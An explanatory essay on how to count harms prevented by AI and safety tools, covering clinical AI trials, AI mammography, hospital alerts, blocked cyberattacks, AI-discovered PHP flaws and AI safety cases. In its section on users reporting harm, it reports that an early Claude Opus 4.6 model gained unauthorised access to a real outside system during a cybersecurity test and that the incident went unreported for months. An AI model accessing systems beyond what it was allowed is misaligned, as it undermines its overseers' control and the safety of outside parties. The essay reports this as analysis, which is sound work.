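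Two weeks is also too short to detect some of the harms the tool might prevent. NPR reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Her claim is stronger than most reported preventions because the alert came before she listened to his heart and the defect was real. If she had sent him home, he might have seemed well for more than 14 days, in which case the trial would have recorded no treatment failure. Another clinician might have found the defect later, and nobody knows how much harm that delay would have done.

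### Advice that introduces a danger

A trial can't separate the harms a system prevents from those it causes, but reviewers can try to by examining individual visits. This was possible with the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open by clicking a button, because the records included what the clinician wrote before asking for advice, the advice itself and the final notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 such visits from 2024.

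The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of these (58%). Clinicians acted on helpful advice much less often. In 118 visits, advice led the clinician to remove or reduce a risk already in their notes. Follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient.

The tool reduced 118 risks and introduced 67, but the difference of 51 doesn't measure net injuries prevented, since some risks were minor and others life-threatening. The reviewers also assumed that the clinician's first notes showed what she would have done without the tool, but she might have corrected some mistakes herself before the patient left.

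Penda's earlier audit of 100 outputs from the same version had found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful by Penda's standard too, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers must have judged differently or seen very different cases. The physicians may have been too strict. One of them contributed 10 of the 37 cases marked as major concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. Careful reviewers reading the same kind of record can report either zero harm or 7.8% harm, so any claim about harmful advice needs to define harm.

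### Breast screening with AI

Screening trials face a similar gap between what a tool finds and what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. Because both groups were screened, the trial does not measure what screening itself achieves.

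Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The cancers not detected at screening were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. That is about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than standard reading, and it did.

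Fewer missed cancers account for less than half of the rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers in the long run, so the other 1.2 per 1,000 must be cancers that standard screening would have found later, cancers that would never have caused trouble, or the result of chance.

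Finding harmless cancers raises the detection percentage too. If AI had added 1.4 harmless cancers per 1,000 and prevented no interval cancers, the share detected at screening would still have risen from about 74% to 78%:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%

The expert panel thinks that the extra detections probably help, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Early treatment helps most with such cancers, but many slow-growing, harmless cancers look the same. The interval cancers are better evidence. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that they tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis, so preventing them should save lives. According to epocrates, the AI group had fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers, which also suggests a benefit.

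Nobody has yet shown that AI-supported reading reduces deaths. Earlier trials showed that mammography does, but adding AI to two radiologists is a much smaller change than introducing screening. If 2 in 1,000 women die of breast cancer in the ten years after a screening and AI cuts this by 5%, a trial would need about three million women in each group to detect the difference reliably. A woman whose cancer AI helped to find may believe that the software saved her life, but as with screening in general, the chance that she is right is probably small.

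### Alerts in hospitals

In an older case, outside researchers found an alert much less accurate than its maker had reported. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an accuracy of 0.63 in 2021. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Epic disputed the conclusions and later revised the model.

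Of the 6,971 stays that the model flagged, only 183 involved patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. These patients were the most likely to benefit from an alert, so at most about one flagged stay in 38 offered a clear chance to prevent harm. A nurse might remember those cases vividly and forget the rest.

Kaiser Permanente, a health system based in California, tested a different kind of alert by staggering its introduction across 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. The software estimated each patient's risk of deteriorating within hours. Nurses working remotely reviewed its alerts and contacted the hospital's staff when they thought a patient needed attention. In 2020 Gabriel Escobar and colleagues compared hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, 15,487 with the system running and 28,462 before it was running at that hospital.

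Among patients with the system, 15.8% died within 30 days of reaching the threshold, compared with 20.4% of those without it. Adjusting for differences between the groups reduced the relative fall in deaths from about 23% to 16%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 22%. Without that adjustment, the effects of differences in patients and circumstances would have been attributed to the software. The result is for software combined with remote nurses and response teams, so a hospital that bought only the software should not expect the same reduction.

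Deaths were common enough among these very ill patients for Kaiser to measure an effect. Penda's patients mostly had infections and minor complaints, so a trial there has far fewer deaths to compare.

### Rare harms

Agweyu and colleagues planned their AI Consult trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A co-author, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Penda could in principle recruit that many in around nine months, since it has 400,000 visits a year and about 46% of visits in the study by Korom and colleagues were eligible and had consent. Following up that many patients by telephone would be much harder, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

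The trial offers limited reassurance about serious harm for the same reason. Reviewers linked none of the serious events to AI Consult, but zero in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. At 400,000 visits a year, that would mean as many as 250 serious events annually. Nothing suggests that the real figure is anywhere near this high, but the trial can't exclude it, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof of safety.

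A larger trial would also keep the tool from more patients for longer. The death of the patient with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the red alerts, shows why some clinics would hesitate to withhold it. The case for doing so depends on real uncertainty about whether the tool helps, and weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates.

### Clinicians who learn from the tool

Clinicians seem to have learned from AI Consult to avoid mistakes. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool. This learning is a benefit, but if it spreads to clinicians without the tool, the trial can understate the tool's effect. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings, and one told Korom and colleagues that better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If the tool cut the treatment error rate from 57% to 47%, and colleagues without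 it learned enough to cut theirs to 55%, the trial would find a reduction of 8 points instead of 10.

The shadow logs offer a rough check on how much learning spread between clinicians. Among those without the tool, the share of visits that started red stayed between 45% and 50% throughout the first trial, so probably little spread to them. Assigning whole clinics to have the tool or not would prevent most of this spread, but with only 15 or 16 clinics, one with unusually good managers could distort the result. Having each clinician work with the tool for a month and then without it would not solve the problem, because she would carry what she had learned into the second month.

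Long use could also have the opposite effect, because relying on automated reasoning may erode clinicians' skills, as Agweyu and colleagues note. If a trial started after years of use and took the tool away from half the clinicians, it might find a large benefit, but part of that benefit would be the tool making up for skills it had weakened.

### Tools that change during the study

A trial measures the version of the software that clinicians used, and makers often change their software. In the first month of its 2025 study, Penda revised the instructions it gave GPT-4o and made the tool faster. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in that month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the improvement largely to Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the tool, but the software had also changed, and the difference between the two figures is just small enough that it could be due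 to chance.

A newer version of Transpara, the commercial program used in the Swedish mammography trial, was on the market before the trial's results appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the program on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms taken between 2009 and 2018. Version 1.7, which the trial used, gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 93.5% for version 2.1.

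For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not yet see, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists already found without it, but no better at recognising interval cancers, where it could have added most. It also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake, 31.4% against 25.2%. The Norwegian data give no reason to think that the trial understates what the newer version can do for interval cancers, even though the overall accuracy score rose.

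Repeating a full trial for every update would be impractical. A clinic network could instead keep the tool in shadow mode for a small, randomly chosen group of clinicians and change the group periodically. Each new version would then have its own comparison group, and the network could pool results over several years to study rare harms. From the shadow logs, the network could tell within days whether an update had changed how often alerts appeared, long before it could tell whether the update had changed how many patients were harmed.

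## Counting prevented cyberattacks

A blocked cyberattack is much weaker evidence of a prevented harm than a corrected diagnosis. Attackers, unlike illnesses, choose their victims, and when a defence stops them they can try again, find another way in or move to a company with weaker protection. Many attempts would also have failed against a server with no security tool.

Attackers can be very selective. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes how one attacker used them, according to the security company Dream. The attacker found about 19,000 firewalls (devices that filter the traffic entering a network) with a search engine for internet-connected equipment, cut the list to about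 5,000, kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and ended with 240 whose software matched the attack. The attack worked on 24. The attacker only left a hidden way back into 22 of these, then concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

A tool that blocked this attacker would have benefited each owner differently. One of the 22 would have avoided a break-in that had not yet caused any loss. The government-affiliated organisation might have gained only a few days, because an attacker targeting that network in particular would probably have looked for another way in.

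### Near misses in security

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets security duties for operators of important services. Its *Article 6 definitions* describe a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that a defence prevented or that did not materialise. Companies may report near misses voluntarily under Article 30, as Legiscope's *NIS2 incident reporting* explains.

The definition covers both good defences and good luck. In *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real (2026) separate the two by asking whether a person or a system made the difference, and whether by acting or by not acting.

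| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A bank employee questions a misspelt payment instruction | An employee believes a fraudulent email but forgets to answer it |
| System | Antivirus software isolates a virus | Malware fails because the victim has not installed the software version it was written for |

The right-hand column matters most for counting because it contains attacks that fail even with no defence. Suppose a filter had deleted the fraudulent email before the busy employee could forget it. The filter's log would show a blocked attack, but the company would have been just as safe without the filter. Van Steen and colleagues count an automatic block as a near miss only if the system was the last barrier, or close to it. A filter at the edge of a network stops many attacks that later defences would have stopped.

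Some near misses come with strong evidence. In 2016, thieves sent fraudulent instructions to transfer nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. A Deutsche Bank employee noticed that "foundation" was spelt "fandation" and asked about it, which exposed the fraud and saved about $850–870 million. The payment instructions were already in the system, so the loss was clearly close.

Companies also have a reason to publicise near misses. Van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which investors valued companies more highly after a ransomware near miss than when no attack had taken place. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) A blocked attack can also be mistaken for a success, because the attacker may already have got in another way, and organisations take 181 days on average to discover a data breach.

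### What "attacks blocked" measures

Security vendors often advertise the number of attacks they have blocked. Analysts can add up the probabilities of harm for automatic braking events because each event is a separate danger, but attempts to attack one server usually are not separate dangers.

Suppose an attacker's program sends 10,000 requests to a server in one night, all aimed at the same flaw, and a security tool blocks them all. If the server has the flaw and the attack is reliable, any one of the requests would have let the attacker in. Judged separately, each block prevented a breach with 100% probability, and adding up these probabilities gives 10,000 prevented breaches. But without the tool there would have been only one breach, because the first request would already have let the attacker in.

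The analyst should estimate how likely the server was to be breached that night without the tool. If 3% of such servers still have the flaw and the attack works on half of those, the probability is 1.5%.

| Way of counting | One server | 1,000 such servers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Most breaches possible | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected breaches prevented | 0.015 | 15 |

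Counting attackers instead of requests removes only part of the error. If 50 attackers try the same flaw on the same server, the chance of a breach can't rise above 3%, because 97% of servers don't have the flaw.

Real counts vary as widely as this example suggests. Several organisations used decoy servers, which exist only to attract and record attacks, to count attempts against the PHP flaws.

- OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers the first 48 hours and reports nine source addresses, one of which sent 269 requests.
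- Delft Threat Intelligence Lab recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by October 26, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.
- GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses between October 21 and 28.

Amazon's count was already in the millions by October 22, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). These totals depend on how many machines each organisation watches and how it defines an attempt. GreyNoise recorded about 500 attempts per address and Delft about 80.

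Of the 209,276 attempts, GreyNoise confirmed two successes on its deliberately vulnerable decoys. Both came from one address, 88 minutes apart, and ran the same commands. That is about one success per 100,000 attempts, but the rate is a poor guide to other servers. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 successes on decoys he had set up to be easy to attack. The chance of success depends at least as much on the server as on the number of attempts.

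The baseline risk also limits how many prevented attacks a vendor can plausibly claim. In the British government's 2025 survey of cyber breaches, about 1% of businesses had been victims of ransomware crime in the previous year. A vendor with 10,000 typical British customers could have prevented roughly 100 such crimes a year, or somewhat more if its customers would have been less protected than average without it. If it claims 50,000, its count includes attempts that would have failed anyway.

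### Flaws that AI finds first

AI systems now also look for flaws in software so that developers can fix them before anyone attacks. Here the developer has no blocked attempt to point to, only a flaw and a repair. Finding the flaw prevents a harm only if several things would otherwise have happened:

expected prevented loss = P(an attacker finds the flaw before a fix) × P(the attacker uses it) × number of unpatched systems breached × loss per breach

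Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, and each is hard to estimate. For the first factor, researchers have measured how often two parties independently find the same flaw. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret exploits (working attacks on flaws) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. That year Trevor Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and put the share at 15% to 20%. The difference makes sense because the RAND flaws came from a group that kept them secret, while many people search browsers for flaws and report them.

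Attackers also ignore most flaws. Jay Jacobs and colleagues found in 2020 that attackers had been seen using only about 5% of the flaws published over roughly a decade. Multiplying the two rates suggests that of 1,000 ordinary flaws found by an AI system, attackers would otherwise have found and used between 3 and 10 within a year. This estimate is probably too low, because attackers concentrate on the flaws most worth using, which are also the ones other people look for. The rediscovery figures also predate AI that could search code well. Two teams using similar models on the same program are much more likely to find the same flaw.

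A developer's claim to have prevented an attack is stronger when attackers already know about the flaw. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had helped to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild". According to Google, its threat analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and Big Sleep found it in SQLite, a database program built into a vast number of devices. Outsiders can use the public record of the flaw and its fix to confirm that it was real. But Google did not publish the signs its analysts saw or name the attackers or their intended victims, so outsiders can't check that an attack was coming or estimate how many systems it would have reached. If Google's account is right, the first probability in the chain is 100%, far higher than for most flaws found by AI.

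### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP flaws have a fuller public record. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first of them in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in an audit that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, writing that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

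Attackers seem unlikely to have found the flaws without AI. According to OffSeq, the flaws affect versions back to PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012, so attackers had 14 years to find them, and nobody is known to have done so. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers with AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. But the model was on general sale, so attackers could have used it too.

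A second, independent discovery of the PHP flaws would be the best evidence that an attacker could have found them too, but accounts conflict on whether there was one. Constantin reports that Google's Wiz team said it had found the flaws independently, weeks after Calif. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account, in which Wiz and others verified Calif's findings. If Wiz did find the flaws independently, rediscovery took weeks instead of years, and an attacker could have been next. This would raise the value of AI searches as a whole but lower the value of Calif's, because Wiz would have reported the flaws a few weeks later and Calif's work would have prevented only the attacks in between.

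The other probabilities are just as hard to estimate. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 22.6 million potentially affected systems exposed to the internet. The table combines this figure with two reasonable sets of guesses.

| Step, if nobody had reported the flaws | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker finds them before a fix | 20% | 80% |
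| The attacker builds a working attack and uses it | 50% | 90% |
| Share of 22.6 million systems breached | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected number of systems breached | about 230 | about 163,000 |

The results differ by a factor of about 700, even before anyone estimates the cost of a breach. The known facts are consistent with AI having prevented either a disaster or almost nothing.

Reporting the flaws also had harmful effects. News of them leaked before the fixes were ready on October 21, and European and British authorities advised organisations to take systems offline. The NIS2 definition covers lost availability, so the downtime should be counted against the harms prevented. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on October 17 and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. The October 17 attempts could mean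 that details had already leaked and the discovery helped to cause them, or that an attacker had found the flaws separately and the fix arrived barely in time.

### What the quiet of October 26 shows

Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation and no sign of mass exploitation. On October 23, the research group Unit 42 had linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but it had withdrawn the link two days later.

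Attacks could have succeeded even though none had been publicly reported. Dream's report of the 24 firewalls appeared three days later, and most of those break-ins had happened on October 23 and 24. Careful intruders try not to be noticed, and five days is short compared with the 181 days that an average breach goes undiscovered.

The lack of mass exploitation is better evidence, because thousands of hijacked websites would have been hard to miss. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said on October 26 that reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was not happening. Arghire reported that by October 30 attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no site running WordPress, the most popular program for building websites.

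The lack of visible attacks could have come from fast patching or from flaws that were harder to exploit than people feared. Unpatched servers help separate the two explanations. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the fixes came out. If the attack had been easy, large numbers of them should have been compromised regardless of how quickly others patched, and there was no sign of this. So the difficulty of the attack probably explains the lack of attacks in the first week better than patching does. This inference is weaker for servers that owners had taken offline or put behind filters.

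But that first week doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had reported the flaws. An attacker would then have had months to perfect the attack in secret, with no patches and nobody looking for it. The security firm Trail of Bits has built but not released an exploit that, according to its chief executive, works against standard server set-ups under normal load. A skilled attacker could presumably have built one too. The title of Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asks whether October was a real emergency or mass hysteria. Things would have been quiet afterwards in either case, so the quiet can't settle the question.

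### Insurers' figures

Insurers count losses instead of attempts, which avoids most of these problems. The British government reports that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for five basic controls, including prompt updates and restricted access to accounts.

Companies that apply for a certificate are probably more careful in other ways, the same kind of selection that made Honda's LaneWatch look effective. How much of the 92% gap in claims is due to the controls depends on how many claims these companies would have made anyway. If they would have made 60% fewer claims than other companies even without the certificate, the controls cut the remaining claims by 80% (0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2). If they would have made 85% fewer, the controls cut the remaining claims by 47%. Small certified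 companies can also get modest cyber cover free with the certificate. If the 92% includes them, part of the gap could come from owners who forget they have the cover or whose losses it would not cover.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared individual controls in 2023 by matching customers' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. The figure was about 2.2 for companies that patched serious flaws within a week and 1.4 for those that used multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The questionnaires are also self-reports, and a company that answers them carefully may well be careful about everything else.

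### Compulsory login checks

The 1.4 for multi-factor login means 29% fewer incidents, which seems inconsistent with Microsoft's own research. In 2023, Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that multi-factor login cuts the risk of an account takeover by more than 99%.

Microsoft's figure applies to a single account, while Marsh's applies to a whole company. An attacker who can't open one account tries another, and a company with 1,000 employees may have an old account without the second check. Marsh found that the check helped only when a company used it for all remote access and all sensitive data. The attacker may also send a fraudulent invoice or exploit a software flaw, neither of which requires a password. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that it prevented 99% of account takeovers while its customers still had nearly three-quarters as many incidents as before.

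Microsoft's figure also comes from accounts whose owners or employers had mostly chosen the extra check. In 2021 Google switched the check on automatically for 150 million people, and then reported that account takeovers among them had fallen by half. Because these users had less choice, this is closer to a natural experiment. But Google chose whom to enrol, starting with accounts that were set up for it, and did not publish a comparison group, so the fall could include a general change in attacks that year. Still, the gap between Google's 50% and Microsoft's 99% suggests that much of the larger figure depends on who takes part and how the analysts count.

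A better documented example is the American state laws that require companies to tell customers when their data has been stolen. Most states adopted such laws between 2002 and 2009, at different times. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after each law and found that identity theft reported to the federal government fell by about 6%. Thieves in one state can use data stolen in another, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

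### Trials of anti-phishing training

Researchers can also run randomised trials. Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, and many employers send fake ones to train their staff. In a trial published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training, or none, after clicking. Trained employees fell for the fake messages only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

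Even if training has a real effect, it is too small to protect the organisation, because an attacker may need only one click. If 10% of 19,500 untrained people click on a message, that is 1,950 clicks. Training reduces the number to about 1,620.

People who completed an interactive version of the training were 19% less likely to fail later tests. They were probably more careful with email to begin with, so a vendor quoting that figure could overstate the training's effect. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page. In an earlier Swiss trial, Daniele Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that training people who clicked did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them less resistant. They also found that employees who reported suspicious messages could help the company detect new campaigns quickly.

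Both trials measured clicks on harmless messages that the researchers wrote. Clicks are not a direct measure of breaches, and a real attacker would change the message once people had learned to recognise it.

### What managers say security AI saves

The most quoted figure for security AI comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which estimates that breaches cost organisations using AI and automation extensively in security $1.9 million less than those using none ($3.62 million against $5.52 million). Researchers calculated these costs from interviews with managers at 600 organisations, who estimated things like staff time and lost business.

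All 600 organisations in IBM's survey had suffered a breach, so it can't show whether AI prevents breaches, just as recorders from crashed Hondas can't show how often automatic brakes prevent crashes. If AI stopped every small breach, the average cost of the remaining ones would rise and AI would look harmful. Organisations that can afford extensive AI also differ from others in size, staff and planning, which all affect how quickly they contain a breach. IBM sells security AI, but the larger problem is the survey's design, which would leave the answer uncertain whoever paid for it.

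### When the number of attacks is rising

All these comparisons become harder when attackers change what they do. CyberScoop reported that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

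Suppose 1,000 companies had 40 breaches last year and then bought a tool that prevents 40% of breaches. Over the next year, attackers became twice as active, so the companies would have had 80 breaches without the tool but had 48 with it. A before-and-after comparison shows breaches rising by 20%, although the tool prevented 32. If attacks had instead halved, the companies would have had 20 breaches without the tool and 12 with it, and the same comparison would show a 70% reduction. Only a comparison with a group that didn't have the tool over the same months gives the correct figure of 40% in both cases.

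AI also complicates the choice of comparison, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. A company might have far fewer breaches with AI defences than it would without them, but still more than it would if nobody had AI.

### Protecting one company or all of them

A trial can also mislead if attackers move from protected companies to unprotected ones. Suppose a trial randomly gives a tool to 100 of 200 companies, and a gang of attackers has time to rob 20 companies a year. The gang sees which companies have the tool, avoids them and robs 20 of the others. The breach rate is 0% among companies with the tool and 20% among the rest, so the tool seems perfectly effective. The companies that have it are safer, but it has prevented no breaches overall, because the gang would have robbed 20 companies anyway. Researchers could detect this by assigning the tool to whole industries or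 regions and comparing the total number of breaches.

Whether a defence shifts attacks to other targets depends partly on whether attackers can see it. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so they couldn't avoid it by choosing another car, and thefts fell across whole cities as LoJack spread. Ayres and Levitt estimated in 1998 that the people who bought it received less than a tenth of the benefit. Owners' reports, or insurers' records of their claims, would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

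Some security measures spread protection in the same way. In 2017 the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the WannaCry ransomware checked before spreading, which stopped the outbreak even for organisations that had never heard of him. Fixing a flaw in PHP partly does this, because anyone can install the new version free. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which can put owners who don't install it in more danger than before. Greig quotes John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo warning that devices too old to receive updates need replacing quickly. Counting only the breaches prevented on patched servers would leave those devices out, so any estimate of what the PHP discovery achieved has to cover both groups, over a period long enough for the slow breaches to come to light.

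## What this evidence can support in a safety case

Regulators and companies usually have to decide about a system before rare or slow-to-appear harms, such as breaches, cancers and crashes, have come to light. In several dangerous industries they base the decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

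A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, for example that cars with a certain braking system injure fewer people than the same cars without it. The evidence consists of trials, crash records, logs and tests. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The scope is the versions, users, places and dates the claim covers.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. In it, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means pursuing aims their developers would reject. The report defines its terms, makes eight numbered claims, and lists limitations and matters outside its scope. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz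 (thezvi) points out that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A critic can therefore challenge one claim and see which others depend on it.

In the February edition of its Risk Report, Anthropic called the risk from models that automate research and development very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety measures, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. The risk could still have been very low, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion.

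### From "it saved me" to "it is safe"

Suppose the maker of the safety system in the running example wants to sell its next version. Its main evidence is that 575 of 10,000 owners said the system had saved them. To conclude that the next version is safe enough to sell, the maker needs six premises:

1. The events that the owners describe took place.
2. Harm would have followed without the system.
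3. The owners who answered represent everyone the system affects.
4. The system prevents more harms than it causes.
5. Prevented harms may be offset against caused ones.
6. The result will hold for the next version and in new places.

The argument needs all six, and good evidence for one does nothing for the others.

Users can be wrong even about whether a system was on, as the driver in Katy, Texas, was. This is the easiest mistake to catch, because the logs show what the car did. Suppose the maker checks the logs for all 575 reports and finds that the system acted in 460 cases. The other 115 owners may have been remembering a different feature or a different car. The maker can only check logs it kept, so it has to decide what to save before it sends out the survey. A chatbot company would check saved conversations instead.

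It is much harder to show that harm would have followed. In this example, only 80 of the 460 reports are true, so in most cases the driver would have been fine anyway. But a safety case needs only the total harm prevented, not a verdict on each event, and a comparison of crash rates can provide that total. A maker with a good trial or natural experiment can therefore leave the owners' reports out of its argument.

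Users' reports matter more where no such comparison exists, for example when a suicidal crisis passes during a conversation and leaves no official record. The best substitute is to have independent raters estimate how likely harm was in a random sample of the reported events, and to check that the implied total of prevented harms doesn't exceed the number expected from the baseline risk.

### People who don't answer

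A survey of owners misses those who died, and the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers whom the system might injure. A maker with a complete customer list can follow up with owners who don't respond and weight the answers to match all owners. That helps with owners who were too busy to reply, but it can't recover answers from people who were never on the list. Death registers, police reports and liability claims, matched to the cars' identification numbers, don't depend on anyone answering a survey.

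AI developers also rely on users to tell them about harm. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considered what would happen if its models behaved badly in places it didn't monitor, and expected the people affected to report a significant fraction of the most serious incidents. A month earlier, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the report's main subject, had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test.

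Nobody reported the incident to Anthropic, which found it on its own in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These incidents were not catastrophes, so they don't refute what Anthropic expected in February. But they show that a company can go seven months without a complaint about something that happened. Searching 481 million transcripts provides much better evidence than a lack of complaints that nothing else happened.

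### Caused harms have names

To show that its system prevents more harms than it causes, a maker has to count both, and people discover them in different ways. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) illustrates this with the withdrawal of Cruise's driverless taxis. In September 2023, a study found that Cruise's taxis in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault crashes than human drivers doing similar work. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She suffered critical injuries. California suspended Cruise's licence, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, took the taxis off the road everywhere. About a year later, it stopped investing in them.

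Lehner and Yeo call this a counterfactual miss, a bad outcome that would not have happened if a human had made the decision. They argue that the accident did not contradict the crash statistics, but that the statistics don't seem to have played a major part in the decision to withdraw the taxis. Everyone knew about the woman under the taxi. If Cruise's cars had spared ten other people an injury that year, nobody, including those ten, could have said who they were.

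In the main example, which uses invented numbers, AI helps doctors at a clinic read scans. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The doctors would find 145 of these cancers alone and 160 with AI. With AI, they find 25 cancers they would have missed alone but miss 10 they would have found alone, for a net gain of 15.

| Effect of the AI | Patients per 1,000 | Chance that anyone discovers it | Expected discoveries |
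|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds a cancer she would have missed | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Doctor misses a cancer she would have found | 10 | 80% | 8 |

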